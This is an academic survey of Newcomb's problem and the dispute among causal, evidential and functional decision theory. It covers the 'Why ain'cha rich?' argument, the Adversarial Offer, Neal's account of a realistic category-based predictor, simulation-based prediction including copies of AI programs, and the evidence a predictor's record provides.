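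Lewis also asked whether a predictor could do this to followers of EDT. Suppose it announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Making that choice would then be excellent evidence of a million, so the choice would be rational according to EDT, and the story contradicts itself. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that irrationality could be so well rewarded unless the reward surprised the agent. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, likewise argues that the taunt doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

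Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, asks what explains the gap in wealth between one-boxers and two-boxers. In a case called Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take two. The one-boxers will be far richer, but only because of their eye color, and a green-eyed agent who copied them would usually get nothing. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, the feature it detects determines who gets the million, just as eye color does in Bluecomb.

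Bluecomb shows that the richer group isn't always the more rational one, but the comparison with Newcomb's problem is less secure. In Bluecomb, an agent who knows the colour of her eyes learns nothing about the box from her own choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence of what the scan found, and defenders of the two theories disagree about whether that matters.

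Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which averages to compare:

| How often the million is in the box | Average for taking one box | Average for taking two |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, as a one-boxer expects | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 10% of the time, as a two-boxer expects | $100,000 | $101,000 |

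Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe thinks each of them should instead ask how the other choice would have done with the same boxes, which means comparing figures within a row. Taking two boxes is $1,000 better in both rows.

Both choices fail Chloe's test in another game, where $100 is behind either a black door or a white door. A predictor that is right 80% of the time puts the money behind the door it expects the player not to choose. Someone who always chooses black averages $20 but would have averaged $80 by choosing white, so choosing black fails the test. Choosing white fails for the same reason. Chloe looks for another way to equalise opportunities, and eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates over the long run, not how much the agent ends up with.

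Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues against the excuse that two-boxers had no opportunity to make more money. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force an agent to act in a certain way but never has to step in, because the agent acts that way of her own accord. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't also excuse two-boxers for lack of opportunity.

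### Decision problems as experiments

Greene traces the disagreement to a choice that any experimenter has to make. An experiment changes one thing, the independent variable, and measures its effect on another. A pharmacist changes the drug and measures the disease. A decision theorist can do the same in thought:

1. Describe everything the agent believes that bears on the decision.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that nobody does badly because of a mistake about the facts.
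3. Work out how well agents do on average when the independent variable changes.

A test of a decision theory can vary either the agent's act or the theory the agent uses. In Newcomb's problem, if we change the act but not the contents of the boxes, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we change the theory before the predictor examines the agent, the contents change too, and a theory that recommends taking one box earns far more. Greene calls theories that pass this second kind of test "success-first".

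The argument for testing theories rather than acts is that being rational shouldn't put an agent at a disadvantage. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, information and luck, we might expect the more rational one to do better. But the thought experiments can't settle which to test. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to choose an act when she reaches the boxes, and a supporter of causal decision theory can say that the effects of acts are therefore what matter.

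Nobody has yet found a success-first theory that satisfies Greene. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory, agents stick to plans they made earlier, which doesn't help someone who first hears about the prediction when she reaches the boxes. Under Christopher Meacham's, she follows the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. But if the prediction was made at noon on 1 July 2017, the best strategy depends on whether she is choosing it before or after then, and without evidence she can't tell which. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

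### The cases against EDT and FDT

CDT's rivals also have cases that embarrass them:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb, with the million visible | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse to pay | Pay | Refuse to pay |
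| Bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take the box with the bomb |

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1 million. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then has a 20.6% chance of escaping cancer and a non-smoker a 79.4% chance, so under EDT, smoking is worth $207,000 and abstaining $794,000. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion.

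The reply that a careful agent would already know her own inclinations is called the "tickle defence". It may rescue EDT here, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same defence can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which would lose the large payoff that made EDT attractive.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. Once she has seen what is in the second box, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually find the second box empty. In a variant where the agent can choose whether to look, Wells calculates that a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking if the predictor is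 90% reliable, because she expects $900,000 if she doesn't look and $101,000 if she does.

FDT recommends taking one box even when the agent can see the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents disposed to take one box can expect about $990,000, and those disposed to take both can expect about $11,000. Here followers of EDT have to explain why they end up with less money. Gallow's Erica says it is unfair to compare the winnings of a person who sees a full box with those of a person who sees an empty one, because they have different evidence and so face different choices. Chloe thinks this is close to her own complaint about Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers usually have more money in front of them.

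The tickle defence doesn't help EDT in XOR Blackmail, where EDT recommends paying $1,000 because payment is a sign that the house has no termites. A homeowner who followed EDT would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never makes a mistake. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so she loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1 million in the other 1%, an average of $10,990. A homeowner who would refuse loses an average of $10,000. Their houses are equally likely to have termites, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference.

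A defender of EDT can reply by comparing only homeowners who received the letter. Among them, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. Price and Ahmed, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, make a related objection to another case against EDT, which they say averages over the wrong set of acts. But CDT's supporters can object to the comparison among letter-holders as they do in Newcomb's problem. The refusers are poorer because of termites that were there before they chose.

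*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents two cases side by side. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets that shock him. Each outlet predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicted that he would, it shocks him either way, and the shock is slightly worse if he holds back. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it plays a nice melody if he touches it and does nothing if he doesn't. Touching the outlet is better for him whichever prediction it made, yet people who leave the outlets alone never get shocked.

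Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, wants to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good. A device gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that Evidentia would refrain today. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she covers her ears, because she would refrain if she knew. Defenders of CDT can say that Causey was going to get a shock anyway and chose the milder one. Defenders of EDT can say that we know what the visitor remembers and forget that Evidentia doesn't know it. Elga holds that the two choices have the same structure, so it is hard to find a decision rule that condemns both professors.

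FDT's supporters accept its advice in Bomb because they judge dispositions by the odds before the prediction. FDT's advice can change with those odds. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 to prevent $1 million of damage, but only if she expects the agent to pay. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and FDT recommends it even to someone already holding the letter. At 0.11%, the average rises to $1,100 and FDT recommends paying.

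Schwarz finds this advice insane when the demand is $1 and the alternative is ruin, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. In another of his examples, Procreation, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but believes that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, so FDT recommends having one. Followers of CDT don't have children and live happier lives. A reader objected that the story becomes contradictory if every generation reasons exactly alike. Schwarz replied that the match between father and son only has to be likely. A supporter of FDT might instead call the problem unfair, since the son's existence depended on what his father did.

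### When the agent could have walked away

These failures are not equally serious. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT does worse than a one-boxer but still gains at least $1,000. In Adversarial Offer, a seller puts money in the boxes she expects the buyer to leave, and a buyer who follows CDT loses an average of 25 cents that he could have kept by walking away. If he pays 20 cents in advance to cancel the offer, he is certain to lose that amount.

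Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the losses in Adversarial Offer far more damaging than winning a smaller prize in Newcomb's problem. One reason is that paying people to use theory Y doesn't make followers of X give up money they could have kept. A slight change to Skalse's problem shows the difference. Suppose the agent can pay $1 for a box that holds $3 if X forbids buying it and nothing if X permits buying it. If X forbids the purchase, its followers miss a $2 profit but keep their dollar. They can lose money only if X permits the purchase. No theory can guarantee that its followers always do as well as everyone else, but a theory can keep them from losing money in this way.

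Avoiding such losses isn't enough to make a theory good. People who followed a rule to refuse every offer would never lose money, but they would miss every bargain. Defenders of CDT may doubt that even a guaranteed loss shows irrationality, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. It would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility and then ignore them when they count against CDT.

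Another defence is that an agent's perspective changes over time, so her choices on different days needn't be consistent. EDT needs this defence too. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of EDT would pay to commit herself to taking one box before she sees them, but she takes both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the defence there because seeing the boxes changes what she can learn from her choice, whereas nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday to the buyer who pays 20 cents.

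Wells designed a case against EDT that tests how much an intervening event can excuse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. A predictor has forecast her choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expected her to pay. In the other two cases, the light is set by a second coin flip. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

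Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected it, and in that case the light could be on only if the box holds the cheque. EDT therefore values paying at $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill, and the value is

2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

With the light off, paying for the box is worth −$3,667 and taking it for free is worth −$4,000. EDT recommends paying the $3,000 whether the light is on or off. But before looking, a follower of EDT values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it for free at $1,000. She foresees that she would pay for the box if she looked, so she pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains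 $1,000 on average.

Seeing the light could explain why her view changes, but she ends up exactly $2,000 poorer than the follower of CDT whichever way the first coin lands. Her defenders might say that she does badly only because she can't bind herself to a plan. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, and they keep their money. The same reply counts against CDT in the 20-cent case, where followers of EDT pay nothing even though they can't bind themselves. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed defends EDT by distinguishing four decision problems that Wells's example could describe and arguing that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

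Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that philosophers should be cautious about cases with several decisions. But the original Adversarial Offer has only one decision, so a change of perspective between decisions can't excuse the buyer's average loss of 25 cents. Someone who wants to keep standard CDT must either accept that loss as the result of a rational choice or argue that the offer is impossible or irrelevant.

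## Could these cases happen?

Adversarial Offer would not threaten standard CDT if nobody could make the offer. Sceptics have long dismissed Newcomb's problem on similar grounds. J. L. Mackie considered several explanations of the predictor's success and concluded in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything we naturally take the story to mean. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls Newcomb's problem science fiction even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. Neal replies to both with a detailed account of a predictor who could operate today.

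### Escher's staircase

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, wrote that Newcomb's problem might be a rock on which Bayesian decision theory founders. By 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem, and he compared such cases to Escher's staircase, which climbs without a break and ends where it began. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, takes the comparison to mean that such a case is impossible, even though no single part of it looks wrong.

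Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, had already tried to locate the flaw, and found it in hidden self-reference. Suppose the agent tries to outwit the predictor. Two statements then describe the situation:

A: I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.

B: The predictor predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that the agent chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses. This resembles the Liar paradox, which comes from sentences such as "This sentence is false." On Slezak's view, the predictor's move just reflects the agent's own choice, so an agent who tries to work out the predictor's move is trying to work out her own. On this view, the problem has no right answer, and we can learn nothing about rational choice from it.

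The contradiction is real, but statement A isn't part of Newcomb's problem. The agent can't see the prediction, so she has no way to defy it reliably, and neither EDT nor CDT advises her to try. The contradiction also requires statement B to hold without exception, but the predictor in Slezak's version is right 95% of the time, so there is no paradox if an agent's choice falls in the other 5%. The argument works much better if the boxes are transparent and the predictor is supposed to be infallible.

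Slezak also cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's claim that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent who is still making up her mind can't coherently say how likely she is to choose each option. But EDT's formula uses the probability that the box is full if she takes one box and the probability that it is full if she takes two, not the probability that she will choose either option.

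Philosophers often suggest ordinary causes for the predictor's success, such as a brain state that leads to both the prediction and the choice. Slezak objects that these are inventions that replace the original puzzle with an easier one. That objection is fair if we are interested in the supernatural link. But EDT and CDT disagree whenever a choice is good enough evidence of something it doesn't cause, and with Newcomb's prizes, any accuracy above 50.05% is good enough. An ordinary predictor can therefore replace the demon without ending the dispute between the two theories.

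Slezak proposes an experiment to simulate Newcomb's problem. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, so a computer could use this signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty before she consciously chooses. Neal objects that the agent needs ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, and that less than half a second is ridiculous. If she does her thinking before the computer reads the signal, her thoughts can influence what goes into the box, and CDT no longer has a clear reason to recommend taking both boxes.

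In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez defended the sceptical view. He examined real situations that philosophers had put forward as Newcomb problems and argued that none qualified. Many fail because of the tickle defence, which says that an agent who knows what she wants learns nothing more from acting on it. Bermúdez challenged philosophers to describe one case fully and explain convincingly how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities it requires.

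### Two prisoners in place of a predictor

In 1979, David Lewis argued that every prisoners' dilemma between people who think somewhat alike is a Newcomb problem, with each prisoner acting as the other's predictor. He was replying to people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too silly to learn from.

Neal gives an example with the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Alice and Sue are embezzling money from their employer and are about to flee to different countries. Neither can pay herself a large sum, so each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the last morning, a change in company policy lets each of them cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself instead. They can't communicate, care only about money, and will never be in this situation again. Leaving the payment alone (cooperating) corresponds to taking one box, and cancelling it (defecting) corresponds to taking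 both.

CDT recommends defecting, because Alice can't influence Sue. EDT may recommend cooperating, because Alice's choice is evidence of Sue's. Lewis measured this evidence by averaging the probability that Sue cooperates if Alice does and the probability that Sue defects if Alice does. EDT recommends cooperating if the average is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor.

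Evidence this weak is easy to come by. Suppose that what Alice knows about people like herself and Sue is equivalent to having seen *a* of them cooperate and *a* of them defect. She thinks Sue is equally likely to do either. If Alice then cooperates, she has one more example of cooperation, and the probability that Sue cooperates rises to

(a + 1) / (2a + 1)

which is 1 / (4a + 2) above one half. As Neal calculates, the rise is large enough for EDT to recommend cooperating unless Alice's knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 examples or more.

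Bermúdez objects that a game isn't a Newcomb problem, but Neal considers this a dispute about terminology, since EDT and CDT still recommend different choices to Alice. Neal's own reservation is that nobody in the story has predicted what Alice in particular will do. Sue's choice is just as good evidence of what any other embezzler of the same type will do. Lewis's argument therefore shows that EDT and CDT can conflict in real life, but Newcomb's problem also has a predictor who singles out the agent.

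### What a real Newcomb problem requires

Of the thirteen conditions that Neal sets for a proper Newcomb problem, four are especially important for whether it could happen:

- Some participants take one box and others take both, and there are careful thinkers among them. If everyone were perfectly rational, they would all choose the same way and prediction would be trivial.
- The predictor has the same accuracy, R, for people who take one box and people who take two.
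- The agent has good evidence that R is the predictor's accuracy.
- Nothing else the agent knows, about herself or anything else, changes her estimate of that accuracy.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Let B stand for everything she knows, including her thoughts while she deliberates. Then the condition is

P(prediction correct | one box and B) = P(prediction correct | two boxes and B) = R

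A predictor's record shows how accurate it is for people in general, but an agent following EDT has to use her own probabilities. If the predictor is wrong about 10% of people, she may have reason to think that she is one of them. If it is wrong about only 0.01%, that is harder for her to believe.

The story of the philosophy student and the oracle Cassandra fails this condition, because the student can work out from Cassandra's single question that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. So the prediction is almost certainly right if she takes both boxes and almost certainly wrong if she takes one. Lewis's average is then about one half, and EDT gives her no reason to take only one box.

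Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her classmates think. Her own choice might then be her best clue to what philosophy students do, and so to what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unlike the other students, Cassandra's success in predicting their choices is no reason to expect Cassandra to predict hers.

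### Sorting people into categories

Neal's predictor works much like Cassandra, but uses more questions. It might record whether people come from North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The answers divide people into 16 categories, and the predictor uses data on how often members of each category take one box. A trait can be useful for prediction even if it has little influence on the choice. Height, for example, is a clue to a person's sex, which may be related to how they choose.

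A simpler example has two categories:

| | Share of population | Share of the category who take one box | One-boxers, as a share of everyone | Two-boxers, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80% | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Category 2 | 20% | 55% | 11% | 9% |

The obvious rule is to predict two boxes for everyone in category 1 and one box for everyone in category 2. This rule correctly predicts 11 of every 15 one-boxers (73%) and 76 of every 85 two-boxers (89%). To make the two figures equal, the predictor can choose 13.9% of category 1 at random and predict one box for them instead. The predictor is then about 77% accurate for both groups. At that accuracy, the expected payoff under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking two, so EDT strongly favors one box, contrary to CDT.

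Collecting the data is harder than doing the calculations. With a million dollars at stake, people may not act as they say they would, so Neal imagines a rich, unscrupulous predictor. It tells a first group of people that its accuracy is, say, 70%, and bribes others to vouch for this. It then checks whether the group's choices would have allowed that accuracy. If not, it starts again with new people and a lower figure, until the claimed accuracy matches what it can achieve. From then on, it can tell participants the truth. Neal admits that the figure might fall all the way to 50%, but thinks this unlikely.

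An experiment from 1992 provides some evidence. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted whether they would take one box or two, based on their earlier answers to questions about prisoners' dilemmas. There was no such program, and only about a dollar was at stake. Sixty-five per cent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. But the rule could be much less accurate and still be right more than 50.05% of the time.

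### What the agent knows about herself

Even a predictor with a good record may not satisfy the condition about the agent's knowledge. If she knows her category and how often the predictor expects its members to take one box, she already knows how likely the opaque box is to be full. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on a gene or the size of her brain, her choice is still evidence about what the box contains, and the condition holds exactly.

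It is also possible that she knows her category but not how its members choose. This sort of ignorance is common even among experts. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker at first assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so that a predictor could be right 90% of the time just by expecting that. Neal calculated what an agent should believe if she has no idea how any group chooses but knows that a predictor with two categories is right 70% of the time:

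| What the agent knows | Accuracy she should expect in her own case |
|---|---|
| Her category contains half the population | 70% |
| Her category contains 80% of the population | 72% |
| Her category contains 20% of the population | 63% |
| The categories are equal, and she has a trait, unknown to the predictor, that 80% of people share | 73% |
| The categories are equal, and she has a trait, unknown to the predictor, that 20% of people share | 56% |

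Only the first row strictly satisfies Neal's condition, but EDT recommends one box in every row, because every figure is well above 50.05%. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree in more cases than the condition suggests, even when the agent's estimates are far from the official 70%. In one of Neal's more extreme examples, an agent with definite opinions about how people choose should expect the predictor to be right with probability 76.9% if she takes one box but only 28.7% if she takes two. The average is 52.8%, so EDT still narrowly favours one box, at $769,000 to $714,000.

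Real people know much more about themselves than these examples allow. An agent might think that her unusual religious upbringing makes her reason differently from everyone else, or she might come up with a clever new argument for taking both boxes and doubt that the predictor could have expected it. Neal suggests that the predictor could reduce this problem by keeping its categories secret or making them very narrow, so that some traits that seem unusual are common within them. He thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine a trial with no fantastic elements, and he doesn't claim that a real one would succeed.

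This answers Bermúdez well because it derives the agent's probabilities from stated assumptions about what she knows. It would be less satisfying to someone who wanted an example that has already happened.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal argues that once we understand how such a predictor works, we should take both boxes. He leads up to this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, and 80% of them would make the same choice, but the agent doesn't know which. Every participant's opaque box contains $1 million if the majority would take one box, and nothing if the majority would take both.

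An agent who thinks that she is a typical Torontonian should treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority would do. If she starts by thinking that either majority is equally likely and then takes one box, the probability that most people would do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Yet whatever the majority would do, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply here, because the opaque box contains the same thing for everyone.

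In the ordinary problem, the predictor treats different categories of people differently, but Neal thinks the same reasoning applies. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, ancestry and the books they have read. Any of these differences might help explain both an agent's choice and the earlier choices that the predictor learned from. Neal thinks that if the agent knew the full explanation, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible explanation, she should take both even if she doesn't know which explanation is correct.

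The philosopher John Pollock imagined a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on a gene, and a test tells the agent which form of it she has. Pollock argued that she should take both boxes whatever the test finds, so she should also take both without the test. Ahmed, defending one-boxing, answers that these are different decisions. Her choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so she can consistently take one box before and two after. Anyone who says this difference matters only if her choice also *causes* something different is assuming that EDT is wrong.

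A one-boxer can also accept everything Neal says about categories. She never needed to believe in a magical predictor, and people who take one box still average $770,000, while people who take two average $231,000. In the impersonal version, she can compare towns where most people take one box with towns where most take two, instead of comparing neighbours. Neal's predictor makes it much easier to believe the case could happen, but it doesn't settle which comparison the agent should make.

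### Near-perfect prediction

A predictor that relies on categories can improve by adding more of them, but Neal doubts that it could ever be right 99.99% of the time. A person's decision may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Predicting her decision seems to require measuring her brain in great detail and simulating both her thoughts and the room where she will have them.

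Simulating a person exactly is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. Under quantum physics, an unknown physical state can't be copied perfectly without disturbing the original. Nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be good enough, or whether a small error would sometimes grow until the simulated person chose differently from the real one.

Suppose it can be done. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how it works and not what it is made of. An accurate simulation of the agent would then be conscious, and its thoughts would be just like hers. So an agent who is deciding what to do can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. With an equal chance of being either, the causal benefit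 of choosing one box is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, as EDT does. Someone who thinks one-boxing is obviously right when the predictor is nearly perfect may be correct, but for a reason that CDT's supporters can accept.

The calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. If she cared only about herself, her choice as a simulation would make no difference to her, because the predictor would soon switch her off. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes in case she was real. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who doesn't know whether she is the real agent or the simulation.

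The result also depends on functionalism. Someone who is sure that a simulation couldn't be conscious can infer that she is the real participant. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like any other statistical method and take both boxes. We could also say that an agent who may be a simulation isn't facing Newcomb's problem, because she can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal would then conclude that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

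Small details of the simulation can change the best choice. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, Neal calculates that the agent does best to choose at random, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real agent might then get the extra $1,000, while it is very unlikely that most of the simulations will take both boxes. The average gain is only eight cents, but it shows that the agent shouldn't treat herself and her simulations as one person who must always make the same choice.

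Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually leave out how the predictor works. On Neal's analysis, this omission can determine the answer:

| | Prediction by category | Prediction by conscious simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Likely accuracy | Modest | Nearly perfect |
| Possible with present means | Yes | No |
| CDT | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| EDT | Take one box | Take one box |
| FDT | Unclear, perhaps take both boxes | Take one box |

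The entry for FDT is unclear because a predictor that uses categories has no model of the agent's decision procedure. Neal points out that if FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, its followers will end up as poor as followers of CDT, and its supporters can no longer say that it succeeds where CDT fails. They could reply that the predictor learned from earlier participants who also had decision procedures, and that the agent should imagine their choices changing with hers, but Neal finds this extravagant. If the predictor uses a conscious simulation, FDT and CDT both give good advice.

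### A case with no stable choice

Newcomb's problem may be feasible when some of its variants aren't. Ahmed devised a variant called Newcomb insurance, in which the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. If he bets that it was right, he wins $25 or loses $75. If he bets that it was wrong, he wins $75 or loses $25. His total payoffs are these:

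| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the agent uses CDT to choose a complete plan. Whatever the prediction was, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking two and betting "right". So he should plan to bet "wrong", but he can't settle on a number of boxes. If he leans towards taking one, he thinks the predictor probably expected that, and taking two looks better ($175 against $75). If he leans towards taking two, taking one looks better ($75 against −$25).

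Neal imagines the agent pressing a button to switch between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out. His final choice depends on exactly when he last pressed it, so it is in effect a fair coin toss. No ordinary predictor can be right about this more than half the time, but the case needs an accuracy above 75% for betting on the predictor to be worthwhile. Ahmed's case could perhaps still happen if the predictor simulated the agent's thoughts in detail, but not if it relied on categories. A designer can't solve this by forbidding the agent to randomise, because the randomness here comes from following CDT, and the rule would in effect forbid the theory that the case is supposed to test.

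Adversarial Offer creates the same kind of indecision, since each box looks worse as soon as the buyer leans towards it. Neal suggests checking whether the argument also shows that Adversarial Offer is impossible, but doesn't try to prove that it does. Lu defended CDT in a similar way by claiming that a man who can't decide between Damascus and Aleppo is already choosing at random.

### Predictable people and programs

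The seller in Adversarial Offer needs much less accuracy than the predictor in Newcomb insurance, because in principle any rate above 50% is enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore argue that a follower of CDT would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe from her. A buyer who changes his mind many times may still have habits that affect where he stops.

The people who lost to the online rock-paper-scissors program also had good reason to be unpredictable. The program used data from other players to predict their next move, much as Neal's predictor uses data from earlier participants. A defender of CDT could say that someone with predictable habits isn't truly following the theory. But then CDT would require a person to outguess the seller or act randomly enough to defeat her, besides calculating expected utility correctly.

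Some predictions in ordinary life also affect how people treat us. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that problems with the structure of Newcomb's are fairly common. Their main requirement is that an act changes the probability of some state of the world that it doesn't cause:

P(state | act) ≠ P(state)

People predict whether their partners will be faithful, employers predict whether their staff can be trusted, and parents predict what their children intend. These predictions are often much better than chance, and if the stakes are high enough, they don't have to be very accurate for EDT and CDT to recommend different actions. But the probabilities in the expected utility formula must be the agent's own. An employee who already knows that she is dishonest may learn nothing about her employer's opinion of her from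 stealing, in which case the tickle defence applies and the theories agree.

Computer programs can be far more predictable than people, since a seller with the source code of a deterministic buyer can predict the buyer's choices without error. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that, in principle, a predictor could plausibly use an atom-by-atom copy to predict any other physical agent that chooses deterministically.

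The quantum obstacle to copying doesn't apply to an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer, because engineers design digital computers so that their states can be copied. Neal describes a predictor who copies such a program and runs the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and so learns what the original will choose before it starts to deliberate. He doesn't assume that the right choice is the same for the program as for a human. For the program, it may depend on whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one, a question that doesn't arise for humans.

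Predicting the buyer's choice by running a copy of the buyer also complicates the case against CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof assumes that the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the buyer chooses. A program that may be the seller's copy can't assume this, because its choice may determine which boxes she fills. The seller can avoid this problem by predicting from past purchases instead. She would no longer be right every time, but she could still make money.

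## Should anyone believe they are in such a case?

A predictor like Neal's could exist, but an agent who meets one can rely only on what it or someone else says about how it filled the boxes. Designers usually remove this doubt by stipulation. *Newcomb's Problem*, an introduction to the case on an online forum, describes the predictor as "unquestionably honest, all knowing".

Designers are entitled to stipulate what the agent believes. A decision theory starts from the agent's beliefs, so a test of the theory should hold them fixed. If she lost money because she trusted a liar, we would learn that she was gullible but nothing about CDT or EDT.

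Outside a thought experiment, finding out what to believe can be the hardest part of a decision. Someone buying a used car spends little effort calculating expected utility and a lot working out whether the seller is lying about the engine. In a thought experiment, the designer removes this task by stipulating what the agent believes. The stipulation can also conflict with the rest of the story, because a rational agent who has seen only what the designer describes might not hold those beliefs.

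### What a perfect record proves

In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy. Omega has been right on each of 100 observed occasions, and it flies away before the agent chooses. Suppose she considers two explanations. Omega may be an honest predictor that is right 99% of the time, or there may be a hidden mechanism that adds or removes the million after each person has chosen. The probability of the record is then

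If Omega is honest: 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If the boxes are rigged: 1

By Bayes' theorem, the record multiplies the odds of trickery against honest prediction by 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7. If the honest predictor would be right only 90% of the time, the factor is nearly 38,000. The record rules out luck, since a guesser would get 100 predictions right about once in 10^30 attempts, but it is not evidence for an honest predictor over a perfect trick.

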